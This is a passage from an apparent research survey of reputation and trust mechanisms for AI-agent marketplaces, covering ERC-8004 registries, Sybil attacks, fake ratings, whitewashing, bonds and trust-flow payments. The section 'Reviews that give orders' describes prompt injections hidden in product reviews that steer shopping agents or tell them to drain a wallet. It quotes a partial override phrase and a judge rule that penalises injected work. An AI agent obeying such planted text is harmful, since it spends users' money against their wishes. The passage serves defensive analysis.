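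But the scheme has other equilibria. If everyone always reports "good", each client earns 1.66 every time, and one that switched to "bad" would earn only 1.38. Honest clients earn 1.37 on average, so clients earn more if they all praise every provider, and the ratings then carry no information. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows how to change the payments so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium when reports have two possible values. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) reaches a similar result by comparing each rater's reports across several tasks, provided the rater follows the same strategy on all of them.

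Kong and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people reported truthfully more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. The task took little effort, and the experimenters told participants only how they would be paid, not that honesty was an equilibrium. Software agents may calculate better than those participants, but that would also help them find the equilibrium where everyone gives praise.

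Bribes are another problem, because an honest report after a bad job is worth only about 0.07 more to the client than a lie. To outweigh a bribe of 5, the ledger would have to multiply all payments by about 73. A client's reward for rating a job priced at 100 could then vary by 66 depending on what a stranger reported. The method also assumes that quality doesn't change from client to client. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that if a seller varies its service strategically, one client's experience may not predict the next client's. A provider that cheats only selected clients does this, so peer prediction suits ratings of competence better than reports of fraud.

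### Retaliation and sabotage

If providers also rate clients, R may hesitate to report P's failure, because P can answer with a false complaint that R is a difficult client. Other providers may then refuse R's jobs or demand more money up front. If many clients stay silent for this reason, the ledger will show too few failures. Publishing both ratings at the same moment prevents P from basing its rating on R's. On a public ledger, each side could first post a hash of its rating and reveal the rating later. P can still take revenge in a later deal if it recognises R. Anonymous ratings would prevent that, but make it harder to check that the rater was a real client.

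A rival has the opposite motive, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that it could hire an agent, receive good work and falsely report that the agent failed, to drive it out of the market. If only paying clients can rate, a false report on the deal in our running example costs the rival 100, less whatever the work is worth to it. But most agent commerce today consists of tiny payments, where the same report might cost a few cents, so a ledger needs to limit the effect of cheap jobs on a score.

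A score can also leave out opinions. In the developers' discussion of *ERC-8004*, a project called Assay Protocol described a score based only on the size of the provider's stake and on escrow records, such as completion rate and delivery speed. A rival can't lower this score just by writing a bad review. However, a poor report counts as a success if the client accepted it, and any mistake or bias of the escrow's verifier directly affects the score.

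### High scores from easy tasks

Suppose a provider did 95 small jobs well at a price of 1 each, but failed all five research jobs it took at 100 each. Its average rating is 0.95. A client with a research job would rely on that average, prepay, and probably lose its money. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a provider can build such a record on purpose.

One remedy is to keep a separate score for each type of task. Here, the score would be perfect for small jobs and zero for research. Tomašev and colleagues go further and suggest replacing the single score with a set of signed credentials, each for a particular skill, such as translating legal documents. The drawback is that there is less evidence for each skill or task type. Under Cairn's formula, ignoring decay, a provider with 20 perfect ratings scores 0.90. If those ratings are spread evenly over ten task types, it scores 0.60 in each,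 below the threshold for the running deal. Somebody also has to define the types and stop providers from labelling easy work as hard.

Weighting ratings by price gives the provider in this example a score of 95 out of 595, or 0.16, which is a much better warning. But a few large jobs then determine the score, so one unlucky failure on a large job can outweigh years of small successes. Two partners can also inflate their scores by paying each other large sums for imaginary work, losing only the fees.

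A market can also limit the value of the jobs a provider may take. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents with little trust a cap on transaction value and closer supervision, then relax both as their record improves. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl 2026), a paper from the identity company MolTrust, gives an example of machine-readable limits that forbid an agent to deal with anyone scoring below 60 and separately cap the value of each transaction. A sliding cap would instead tie the value limit to the provider's record. If a provider could take jobs up to twice the size of the largest it had completed, starting at 1, it would need seven successful jobs before it could accept one for 100. As with a bond, the cap would have to apply to the total value of its open jobs.

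Caps limit how much a client can lose to a provider whose record consists only of trivial jobs. However, they also keep capable newcomers out of work they could do well, and a patient cheat can still build a record until it qualifies for large jobs, then cheat on one.

A client could avoid relying on a single score by searching the reviews for similar work. Cairn offers this kind of search, and Chard and colleagues tested it with 894 descriptions of past tasks. The tool or data source that an agent had used appeared in the top five results 65% of the time. For tools and data sources with mostly bad ratings, the figure was 34%, because descriptions of failures resemble the original request less than descriptions of successes do. A client that searches this way may therefore miss warnings about poor tools and data sources.

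### Reviews that give orders

Review text helps a client understand a score, but it also lets strangers write text that will be read by the model that spends the client's money. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how an attacker could hide instructions in a product review to promote one product or discredit others. Two test environments use this attack against shopping agents. In *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a planted review recommends a particular rival product, and the attack counts as successful only if the agent buys that product. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), a malicious reviewer tries to stop the agent from buying the product it was looking for.

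A review can influence an agent without containing a command, and a filter that looks for commands would miss that influence. According to *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an earlier study called ABxLab found that changing prices, ratings, product order and persuasive wording caused large, predictable shifts in what language-model agents chose.

Malicious text on a blockchain is permanent. A developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion proposed a filter that removes suspicious phrases and labels the rest as outside data before a model reads it. In the developer's own example, the filter deletes the word "ignore" from an attack but leaves "previous instructions and drain the wallet". The developer acknowledged that disguised characters, encoded text or an attack spread over several sessions may get past the filter, and wanted a person to approve payments separately.

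Automatic raters face the same danger, because a provider can include instructions to the judge in its work. Cairn tells its judge to give such work the lowest score, and the judge flagged 18 attempted injections among the Moltbook comments. But this rule could punish an honest search agent for returning a web page where someone else had planted instructions.

A stronger defence is to separate the model that reads reviews from the agent that makes payments. The reading model has no access to the wallet and can pass on only a number or a choice from a fixed list. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* takes this approach. The paying agent loses the explanations that made the reviews useful. An instruction planted in a review can still make the reading model return a false number, but it can't make the wallet send money elsewhere.

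## Fake identities and fake ratings

Keeping the model that reads reviews away from the wallet doesn't protect against false ratings. The easiest way to produce false ratings is to invent clients. A blockchain identity is a pair of cryptographic keys, which a program can generate for free in a fraction of a second. A provider that has never done a job can create twenty clients, have each give it top marks, and show the next real client a perfect record.

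Computer scientists call the use of many fake identities to gain influence a Sybil attack, after *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by John Douceur. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that Sybil attacks threaten any process that treats the number of agents as evidence, and that an attacker can also take over other people's agents instead of creating new ones. Its example is Moltbook, the social network for agents, where security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per person. Running many agents is not in itself fraud, but if each agent had one vote in a rating system, those 17,000 people could cast 1.5 million votes.

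### Copying the whole market

In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no symmetric reputation function can resist this attack. A reputation function computes scores from a graph of a market's ratings, in which each agent is a point and an arrow from one agent to another records how well the first rates the second. The function is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of arrows and gives no agent special treatment, so two agents that swapped places in the graph would also swap scores. The plain average and Cairn's formula are both symmetric.

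The proof works by copying the graph. Suppose an honest agent H has the highest score in the market and a cheat has a low one.

1. The cheat reads the public ledger and creates one fake identity for every agent in the market, including a fake H.
2. It makes the fakes rate each other exactly as the real agents rated each other.
3. The ledger now contains two identical networks with no arrows between them. A symmetric function cannot tell them apart, so the fake H gets the same score as the real one.

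The cheat now controls an agent that ties for first place without having done any honest work. With 99 copies, a client that picks at random among the top scorers has a 1% chance of hiring the real H. The only symmetric functions that prevent this attack always give every agent the same score, which makes them useless. The proof assumes fake ratings are free, so a market that charges for ratings can make the attack expensive but not impossible.

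Some asymmetric functions avoid this problem by measuring trust from a fixed starting point, such as the client that is asking. No arrow leads from that client into the copied network, so every fake scores zero. Cheng and Friedman describe a family of such functions, based on paths and flows through the graph, and give conditions under which they resist Sybil attacks. One example is maximum flow, the largest amount of trust that can pass from the client to the provider if each arrow can carry only a limited amount.

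A fixed starting point for trust does not prevent manipulation by itself. EigenTrust starts from a set of pre-trusted agents, but two colluding agents can still raise their combined trust by rating each other.

### What ERC-8004 records

ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for public agent registries, leaves the Sybil problem to whoever uses its data. It divides the work among three smart contracts, with one copy of each per blockchain:

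- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a registration file that lists its services. The number is a token, so the owner can transfer it to someone else.
- The Reputation Registry stores feedback from clients. Each entry has a value, one or two free-form labels such as "uptime", and an optional link to a file with more detail, such as proof of payment. A client can revoke its feedback, but the entry stays visible.
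- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for instance by a bonded verifier that repeats the computation.

Early drafts of *ERC-8004* had stricter rules for feedback. In the first, from August 2025, the provider authorised a client to leave feedback when it accepted the client's task. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site required a signed authorisation and limited scores to between 0 and 100. Authorisation would have blocked slander from anyone who had never hired the provider. But a provider could still authorise its own fake clients, and Sybil attacks remained possible, according to the later draft.

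The deployed contracts have neither rule. Anyone can rate any agent without having dealt with it, and the value can be almost any number. Quicknode's developer guide, *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), describes the open-ended values as intentional because they let clients report different kinds of measurement. The only restriction is that an agent's owner or authorised operator cannot rate it, but Xiong and colleagues point out that an owner can get around this with a new wallet. The contract averages ratings only from a list of reviewers that the caller supplies, so a client must already know which reviewers to trust. The standard's designers expect other services to rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist.

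The Validation Registry was not in real use when researchers last looked. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it in late April as running only on test networks, while a working group settled how it would handle evidence from secure hardware. Xiong and colleagues found no copy on the three main networks they studied by 13 May. In July, 0G Labs (2026) reported that it had deployed the identity and reputation contracts on its own blockchain, and that the standard was still a draft. The standard's ratings are meant mainly for low-stakes tasks, and the validation meant for high-stakes tasks was still missing.

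### What the registries contained in May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and reputation record on three blockchains, from the contracts' launch in early 2026 until 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
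| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback with no evidence of a transaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median fee to post one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On Ethereum, 53% of registered agents had no link to a registration file. This is not necessarily a sign of fraud, because some platforms register identities in bulk for their users. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

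"No evidence of a transaction" means the feedback came with no file naming a payment or a task. An honest client might have paid without attaching proof, so the researchers also checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever made the kind of USDC payment that x402 uses, to anyone. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. Some of the others may have paid by ordinary transfer or from a different wallet, but that seems unlikely to explain most of them.

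The values also measure different things. On Base, 764 values were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures. On Ethereum, reviewers used the label "review" for scores out of 5 and for scores out of 100. An average of all these values has no clear meaning, and limiting it to one label doesn't fix the problem. The researchers also found almost no correlation (0.05) between the BNB Smart Chain and Base scores of 159 agents that had feedback on both.

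### Raising a score from 80 to 90

Suppose a provider has ten ratings that average 80, and clients hire only agents with an average of at least 90. The formula given earlier for shifting a plain average shows what single rating would be enough:

11 × 90 − 10 × 80 = 190.

The deployed contract accepts a rating of 190. If clients ignore anything above 100, the provider needs several top ratings instead. For *n* existing ratings with average *m*, a threshold τ and a maximum rating *v*, Xiong and colleagues give the number as

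*n*(τ − *m*)/(*v* − τ), rounded up.

If an agent has ten ratings averaging 80, ten fake ratings of 100 would raise its average to 1,800/20 = 90. At the median fees, the fake ratings cost less than 3 cents on Base and 55 cents on Ethereum, plus a little to set up new wallets. Lowering a score takes fewer ratings. Four zeros would pull the same average from 80 to 57.

Most real agents have so few ratings that manipulating their scores takes fewer than ten fake ones. For the median agent on each chain, a single rating of 100 was enough to raise the score to 90, so the median cost of manipulation was one rating fee, between $0.0027 and $0.055 depending on the chain. Agents on Base with traceable payments had received a median of $0.70, about 259 times the cost of the attack there. That figure is past income, not what an attacker could steal, and the study did not examine whether manipulated scores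 had cost anyone money.

In the running deal, a provider's reputation is worth 360 in later business, but it deters cheating only if it is hard to replace. A provider that can buy an equally good score for 3 cents loses only 3 cents when cheating ruins its old one.

The researchers recommend a fixed range for each label, a cap on each reviewer's influence, and a median or trimmed average instead of a plain one. All three are worthwhile. A cap would limit reviewers like the one on Base who had rated the same agent 1,181 times, and a single rating of 190 would barely change a median. But none of these measures stops a provider from opening a new wallet for each fake rating. If ten honest ratings are all exactly 80, ten fake ratings of 100 raise the median to 90, and an eleventh raises it to 100.

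### Reviewers with a common funder

A new wallet needs a little of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, so Xiong and colleagues estimated how many reviewers were fake by tracing this funding. For each reviewer, they found the wallet that first sent it money, then followed the chain of first funders back to its origin. They flagged reviewers that shared an origin, on the same blockchain or across several.

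This rule can flag honest people. Two strangers who fill their wallets from the same cryptocurrency exchange may have the same first funder. The rule leaves out funders that are smart contracts, but exchanges commonly pay customers from ordinary wallets, which the rule as stated includes. An employer that funds its staff's wallets would also make them look like one party. The rule can miss real Sybils too. An attacker could fund each wallet from a different source, or fund them all through a smart contract. In a separate check of contract-funded reviewers, the researchers found an operator that had funded 80 wallets on Base through a smart contract. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction.

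The flagged reviewers' behaviour suggests that many of the flags are right. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all feedback there. Nearly three-quarters of those ratings were exactly 70. Software almost certainly produced them, but 70 is an odd choice for someone trying to inflate a reputation. Among agents on that chain with both flagged and unflagged feedback, removing the flagged feedback raised the median agent's score by 9.1 points. On Ethereum, it lowered the score by 11.0 points. A flag is therefore better evidence that one party controls several reviewers than that they were trying to inflate scores.

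*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) examines feedback on the first 10,000 agents, which all registered within eight hours. One address wrote 645 of the 980 ratings, so a client that sees hundreds of ratings may be seeing one rater's opinion. Some frequent raters may be honest monitors, since common labels in the data include "liveness-check", which suggests automatic tests of whether an agent is online. Liu presents concentrated ratings as a reason to look closer, not as proof of malice.

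The problem is a little less severe on Ethereum, where flagged reviewers wrote less than half of the feedback. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that, after statistical adjustment, more active agents there tended to have better reputations. The scores may therefore contain some information, although active agents are not necessarily honest.

### Trust as a limited capacity

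AgentValve, a payment system designed by Zhang and colleagues, uses maximum flow. Each agent trusts certain others up to a limited amount of money. A client can pay a provider only if the paths of trust from one to the other have enough unused capacity to cover the whole payment.

In their example, A and C are honest and B is a cheat. Two links lead from the honest agents to B's side, each with a capacity of 10. B creates four fake identities and declares trust of 1,000 between them. Every path from A or C to any of B's identities still crosses one of the two links, which together form what mathematicians call a cut. The honest agents can therefore have at most 20 at risk with B's whole group at any moment, however many identities it contains. In the running deal, neither could prepay 100 to any of B's identities.

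A payment works as follows.

1. The client finds one or more routes to the provider, using its own software or an outside service.
2. A smart contract checks that every link has enough free capacity. It then pays the provider and reserves the amount on each link, all in one transaction, so two payments cannot rely on the same capacity.
3. The client leaves feedback. Good feedback frees the reserved capacity and creates extra trust, equal to the payment, directly from the client to the provider. Neutral feedback only frees the capacity. Bad feedback destroys it.
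4. If the client leaves no feedback by the deadline, the contract treats it as neutral.

Unlike escrow, this doesn't get a cheated client its money back. It limits how much all honest clients can lose at once.

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve with up to 10,000 fake identities, on a network derived from real Ethereum transactions and on artificial ones. They compared it with two simple policies that let an agent receive more money as the count or total value of its good feedback grew. With 10,000 fakes, the simple policies allowed 10,000 times the original exposure, while AgentValve's limit stayed the same. In the example above, the exposure would be 200,000 under the simple policies and 20 under AgentValve. The test confirms that the program behaves as the mathematics predicts, but it does not show how AgentValve compares with a better rival, because the simple policies had no safeguards.

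### What AgentValve leaves open

The limit of 20 applies only at any one moment, so total losses can exceed it over time. A provider can earn more trust through honest work and good feedback. If each job uses all the available capacity, seven good jobs raise a client's trust from 1 to 128, and the provider can then cheat on a job worth 100. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that a client may not notice bad work before the deadline. The contract then treats the job as neutral and restores the capacity, so the provider can cheat again. With a capacity of 100, clients would lose 500 to five unnoticed frauds in a row. AgentValve therefore works best for jobs whose quality a client can judge quickly.

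Malicious clients can also leave false bad feedback, which destroys trust between honest agents along the route. An attacker can do this only with capacity that it gained by paying honest providers. If routes can have at most ten links, each unit it has paid can destroy at most nine units of honest trust. In the Ethereum-derived network, the average for five chosen attackers never exceeded 3.6 units destroyed per unit paid. An attacker can also hold capacity by paying and then waiting for the deadline, and can repeat this once the contract frees the capacity.

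The system needs some honest agents to start from, which Zhang and colleagues call TrustRoots. Whoever sets up the system chooses them and gives them some initial trust to extend. A new provider can buy trust from a TrustRoot's preset budget by paying an equal, nonrefundable amount. In the running example, a newcomer would pay 100 for the right to receive 100. A cheat that took the client's money would only break even, while an honest newcomer earning 40 per job would recover the fee on its third job. A newcomer could also pay less and start with smaller jobs. These calculations all depend on the TrustRoots being honest. If one were secretly a cheat, clients who trusted it would also end up trusting its fake identities.

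At the gas prices in the study, an ordinary payment over a single direct link costs 4 to 21 cents in fees. That is trivial for a $100 deal, but it is 15% to 81% of the average x402 payment of 26 cents. Longer routes cost more.

For now, refused payments would be a greater obstacle. On the Ethereum-derived network, the researchers tried 100 payments of at most about $12 each. The network had too little capacity for 44 of them by any route. Even with up to ten links per path and eight paths per payment, only 50 went through. On denser artificial networks, nearly all payments succeeded under the same limits. AgentValve may therefore work much better in a mature market than in today's, where most agents have hardly dealt with anyone.

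### Ratings that cost money or require a person

Markets can also try to make each fake rating more expensive. The table compares the cost of ten fake good ratings for jobs priced at 100.

| Requirement for a rating | Cost of ten fake ratings | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERC-8004 on Base) | About 3 cents | No protection |
| Proof of payment | Transaction fees only | The provider can pay itself |
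| Proof of payment, with a 5% market fee | 50 | Honest agents pay the fee too |
| Proof of personhood | The help of ten people | People can lend or sell their credentials |

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a real payment or task. This makes slander costly, but it does little to stop providers from rating themselves highly, because a provider can pay itself from another wallet and lose at most the transaction fee.

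A fee on every payment makes fake ratings expensive, since the provider can't recover the fee. At 5%, twenty fake ratings would cost 100, as much as a provider can gain by taking one client's payment and not doing the work. But a provider that collects from ten clients before the first bad rating appears takes 1,000, so the fee would have to be far higher to deter it. Even a 5% fee takes an eighth of an honest provider's profit of 40 on every real job.

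*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Circle, the company that issues USDC, presents a way to get more protection out of past payments. It scores providers from the point of view of one client. Suppose that client has spent 50 with provider K, and another client has spent 30 with K and 80 with provider N, which the first client has never used. This route gives N a score of 30, the lowest of the three amounts. The basic version of the method adds up such routes as a maximum flow, so no score can exceed the 50 that the first client has spent.

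N's owner could fake that score by creating a client that pays N 80, since the money would stay with the owner. But the fake client would also have to spend 30 with K, a real business that would keep the money. The owner would get K's services in return, so its true loss may be less than 30.

The researchers applied the idea to 66 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million and tested it on 813 clients. For 23.6% of clients, one version ranked first the provider that the client chose next, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by total number of customers. Manipulating that version cost an attacker about 20% of what the clients had spent, compared with 0.9% for a method that counts shared customers.

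Predicting which provider a client will choose doesn't test whether the provider is honest, because many clients may choose a bad one. The protection also grows only with the client's own spending. The average client in the data had spent about $37, and 20% of that is roughly $7.50, well below what a cheat could gain from a job priced at 100. The method also assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers the client already uses, so the guarantee doesn't cover a cheat that has done one small honest job for the client. A client with no purchases gets no scores.

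Proof of personhood limits identities directly. A trusted issuer or a cryptographic scheme certifies that a different person stands behind each credential, without necessarily revealing who that person is. If a ledger counted one rating per person for each provider, the people behind Moltbook's 1.5 million agents could give a provider only about 17,000 ratings in total. Xiong and colleagues similarly want to limit influence per principal, not per address. Ramji and colleagues object that a credential shows who is behind an agent but not whether its work is good, and that identity standards made for people fit software agents poorly. Raters as well as providers also need credentials, and many honest clients are companies' agents with no particular person behind them. A market that accepts only certified people would lose those clients' ratings. If it also accepts companies, it needs some way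 to stop an attacker from registering a hundred of them.

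## Discarded, sold and altered identities

When identities are easy to create, a provider can also exploit genuine ratings. It can cheat a client, drop the name with the bad record and return under a new one, which is called whitewashing. It can sell a well-rated name to someone else. It can also keep the name but change the software behind it, so that the old ratings describe an agent that no longer exists. The earlier estimate that a good reputation is worth 360 to a provider was based on a cheat losing all its future business. A cheat that can restart under a new name loses much less.

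### What a reputation attaches to

Most ledgers attach an agent's ratings to a cryptographic key, or to a registry number that a key controls. A ledger could instead attach them to the agent's owner, its language model, or its whole setup of model, prompt and tools. The table shows what happens to the ratings in each case.

| Ratings attach to | Someone copies the agent | The owner upgrades it | A different model runs behind the same key | The owner sells it |
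|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key | Copies with the key share one record | Record continues | Record continues | Buyer gets the record with the key |
| The owner | All the owner's copies share one record | Record continues | Record continues | Buyer's own record applies |
| The model | Everyone who uses the model shares one record | A new model starts again | The other model's record applies | Record continues |
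| Model, prompt and tools | Identical copies share one record | Any change starts a new record | A new record starts | Record continues until the buyer changes something |

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define an agent as its identity, its memory and its code, including prompts and tools. They treat the language model and the computer it runs on as replaceable. In one case they moved a working agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and it kept its name, memories and task history. They don't claim that it behaved the same afterwards. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tests whether an agent still fits its declared character when the model changes, but not whether two runs belong to the same party.

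An operator can also copy an agent's files to a second server. Both copies then have the same identifier, and each could accept prepayments based on the same record. Zhao and Zhao's system lets only one copy at a time act for the agent, but they acknowledge that a rogue copy with its own working credentials can ignore this rule.

Changing the model is the easiest way to misuse a record attached to a key. Suppose a provider earns 100 perfect ratings with a good model, then switches to one that always fails. Under Cairn's formula, ignoring decay, the provider could fail 49 jobs in a row before its score fell below the two-thirds that a client needs in the running deal. If the ledger cut old ratings to a tenth of their weight when the model changed, four failures would be enough to bring the score below that level.

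A provider can also make a less obvious switch, to a cheaper model that does passable but worse work. If this cuts its cost per job from 60 to 20, its profit per job rises from 40 to 80. With a discount factor of 0.9, the switch pays if the provider can complete at least seven jobs before clients leave for good.

An AI developer pointed out in the public discussion of *ERC-8004* that an agent's signature does not cover its language model. The reply was that validators can check the model if a service promises a particular one, and that clients of other services can rely on reputation. But changing the model makes an agent's existing reputation a less reliable guide to its behavior.

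*ERC-8259*, a draft for another agent registry, includes a fingerprint of the model in each agent's identity. One commenter suggested that every new model should start its reputation from scratch. This is simple, but it penalises an owner for fixing a security flaw. Under Cairn's formula, again ignoring decay, an agent needs four perfect ratings to get its score back above two-thirds, so an agent that changes every few jobs might never reach that level. The draft's proposer suggested linking each version to the one before and passing on part of the reputation, starting afresh only after major changes. This seems better, although someone still has to decide how much to pass on and which changes are major.

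Much of the difficulty arises because clients use a record both to predict the quality of work and to deter fraud. Quality depends on the agent's setup, meaning its model, prompt and tools. The threat of lost business deters fraud only if the loss falls on whoever receives the money. A ledger could therefore keep quality ratings for each setup and breaches for each owner. Keys are easy to check, but they don't guarantee that the setup or the owner has stayed the same. As Gatta and colleagues put it, ERC-8004 supplies a protocol identity and not an economic one.

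### Cheating and starting again

If clients treat new names the same as old ones, a provider can take a payment of 100, do no work, and return under a new name next period. It gains 60 by cheating and loses nothing later.

An entry fee for each new name can remove this gain. The cheat pays the fee next period, so at a discount factor of 0.9, a fee of about 67 costs it 60 in today's terms. If clients discover only half of all frauds, the fee has to be about 133, because a cheat that escapes notice keeps its old name. If they discover fewer than one in six, the fee would have to exceed 400, an honest provider's total expected earnings, so honest newcomers would stay away too.

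When new names are free, clients have to treat newcomers worse than established providers, as Friedman and Resnick (2001) prove in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, players meet at random each period and choose to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each. If one player cheats a cooperator, the cheater earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Two players who cheat each other earn nothing. A fixed share of players leaves each period and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but can't tell a cheater with a new name from a newcomer.

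If players cannot change names, others can deter fraud by cheating an offender in the next period. When new names are free, the offender can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any fraud, but this is as fragile as Kandori's contagion, because in a large market somebody makes a mistake almost every period.

The arrangement that still works when players can change names is "paying your dues", in which newcomers cooperate even though established players cheat them some of the time. Anyone who drops a bad name has to go through this again. If a tenth of the players leave each period, the arrangement reduces the average payoff from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better when the market is large and mistakes are rare but never disappear.

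In the running example, a newcomer could pay its dues by charging less for its first job. If it charges 33 instead of 100, it loses 27 on that job and the client gains 117. Restarting then costs a cheat 67 in the next period, as the entry fee did. Friedman and Resnick argue that dues of this kind waste less than a slow start with small jobs, because someone else receives what the newcomer gives up. By their reasoning, a discount is better than the caps on newcomers' jobs discussed earlier, although a cap also limits clients' losses.

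### Entry fees and names issued once

One advantage of a fee over a bond is that nobody has to rule on whether the provider broke its promise, because the provider never gets the fee back. Clients only have to notice fraud and avoid the name the provider used.

Honest newcomers have to pay the entry fee too. In the running example, an agent that expects to do only one job would earn 40, so it would not pay 67 to enter. Fees also affect rich and poor players differently. In Friedman and Resnick's example, rich players care only a hundredth as much about each unit of money as poor ones do. If a tenth of players leave each period, a fee has to be about 111 to deter the rich, but a lifetime of cooperation is worth only 10 to a poor player. Dividing the fees equally among participants would reduce the burden, but it would encourage people to stay in the market just to collect their share, and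 those who leave early would still lose money.

Their preferred remedy is a name that each person can obtain only once in each market. An issuer checks who the person is without learning which name they will use. It works through a blind signature:

1. The person creates a new pair of cryptographic keys and disguises the public one by multiplying it by a random number.
2. They sign the request with a key tied to their real identity and send it to the issuer.
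3. The issuer checks that this person has not already had a certificate for this market, then signs the disguised key.
4. The person removes the disguise. This leaves a valid certificate for a key that the issuer has never seen.

The person should wait a random time before using the new name, or the issuer could guess from the timing whose it is. People may still trade under ordinary names, but others will not trust them, because anyone who intends to behave well has a reason to use the certificate. Friedman and Resnick show that this scheme restores nearly full cooperation without an entry fee.

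The scheme shares the weaknesses of proof of personhood. Losing a key also does more harm, since its owner cannot simply get another. If the issuer offers replacements, it needs a way to transfer the old record to the new key, or cheats will report their keys lost to escape their records.

### A better record means more to steal

A flat entry fee stays the same as a provider's business grows. A fee of 67 deters fraud on one job of 100, but a provider with ten such jobs open gains 600 by cheating on all of them. Gatta and colleagues built their economic model around this problem. In the model, an agent's record has a score and a depth, which is the amount of evidence behind the score. Improving either brings the agent more business, which also gives it more of other people's money to steal.

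Let *v* be the volume of money the agent handles in a period, θ the share it could steal, *f* its fee as a share of volume, and *R* the cost of restarting after a fraud. Ignoring effort and future income, cheating pays when

(θ − *f*)*v* − *R* > 0.

Suppose the agent can steal half of the volume, charges a 5% fee and needs 10 to restart.

| Volume | Amount stolen | Fee given up | Restart cost | Gain from cheating |
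|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 10 | −1 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 10 | 440 |

The agent breaks even at a volume of about 22. An agent may therefore behave honestly for months before it has a profitable chance to cheat. The good record it builds in that time then brings in enough money to make cheating worthwhile.

A bond that grows with volume can offset this. Let the bond be a share *s* of volume, and let *a* be the cost per period of locking up one unit of capital. The model charges this cost only to agents that stay honest. Cheating now gains

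(θ − *f* − *s*(1 − *a*))*v* − *R*,

and the bond removes the immediate gain at every volume up to a maximum *V* if *s* is at least

(θ − *f* − *R*/*V*)/(1 − *a*).

When *V* is 1,000 and capital is free, the threshold is 44%. An honest agent earns 50 in fees at that volume, and the next table shows what the bond costs it.

| Cost of capital per period | Bond needed | Cost to an honest agent | Share of its fee income |
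|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 440 | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 444 | 4.4 | 9% |
| 4% | 458 | 18.3 | 37% |

The same percentage applies to small agents that have nothing to gain by cheating. An agent with a volume of 20 must lock up about 9, although the restart cost alone deters it. If capital is free, a market could instead require a deposit of 45% of volume, minus 10. Agents below the break-even volume would then deposit nothing, while an agent with a volume of 1,000 would still deposit 440.

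### When future income counts

These bonds are large because the comparison covers only one period. An agent that cheats also gives up future fees, and a busy agent gives up more of them. Gatta and colleagues show which effect wins when reputations change very slowly and a cheat has to restart under a new name. With no bond, and with δ as the discount factor, a better record makes cheating more tempting if

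θ > *f*/(1 − δ).

The right-hand side is the value of all present and future fees on one unit of business. If half the volume can be stolen and the fee is 5%, the two sides are equal at a discount factor of 0.9. A better record makes fraud more attractive when the discount factor is below 0.9 and strengthens the reason to stay honest when it is above.

The running deal is safer in this respect. The provider can take the whole 100, but it keeps 40 if it works honestly, so honest work earns it more when its discount factor is above 0.6. The earlier reputation calculation gave the same threshold. The danger is greatest for agents that handle large sums for a small fee, such as those that trade or convert a client's money.

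Future income can greatly reduce the bond required. In the baseline case from the discussion of deposits (70% of volume stealable, a 6% fee), a cheat that starts again under a new name attracts only 1% of the maximum volume. By the slow-change formula, with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent without a bond gains by cheating once its volume passes about 45% of the maximum. If locked capital costs 3% per period, a bond of about 8% of volume removes the temptation at every volume. If only one period's income were counted, the bond would have to be about 61%. But the 8% figure depends on a cheat practically never rebuilding its business, which is optimistic for a market where new names are cheap and ratings are for sale.

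Gatta and colleagues then solved the full problem by computer for records that change at ordinary speeds. They measured the share of possible combinations of score and depth at which cheating was the agent's best choice. Larger bonds and greater patience generally reduced this share. The slow-change formula was almost exact when each period's result moved the record by 0.1%. It became less accurate at 1%, 10% and 20%, and as the changes grew, a better record eventually made cheating more attractive in some cases and less attractive in others.

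The simulations also compared two consequences of fraud. A cheat either had to start again under a new name, or kept its old name with a lower score and most of its track record. Cheating was generally the best choice in fewer cases when the agent had to start again. New names attracted hardly any business in these simulations, so the result does not contradict the worry about whitewashing. A real cheat can choose whichever option suits it better. A market therefore has to make fraud ruin the old name and make a new name a poor substitute.

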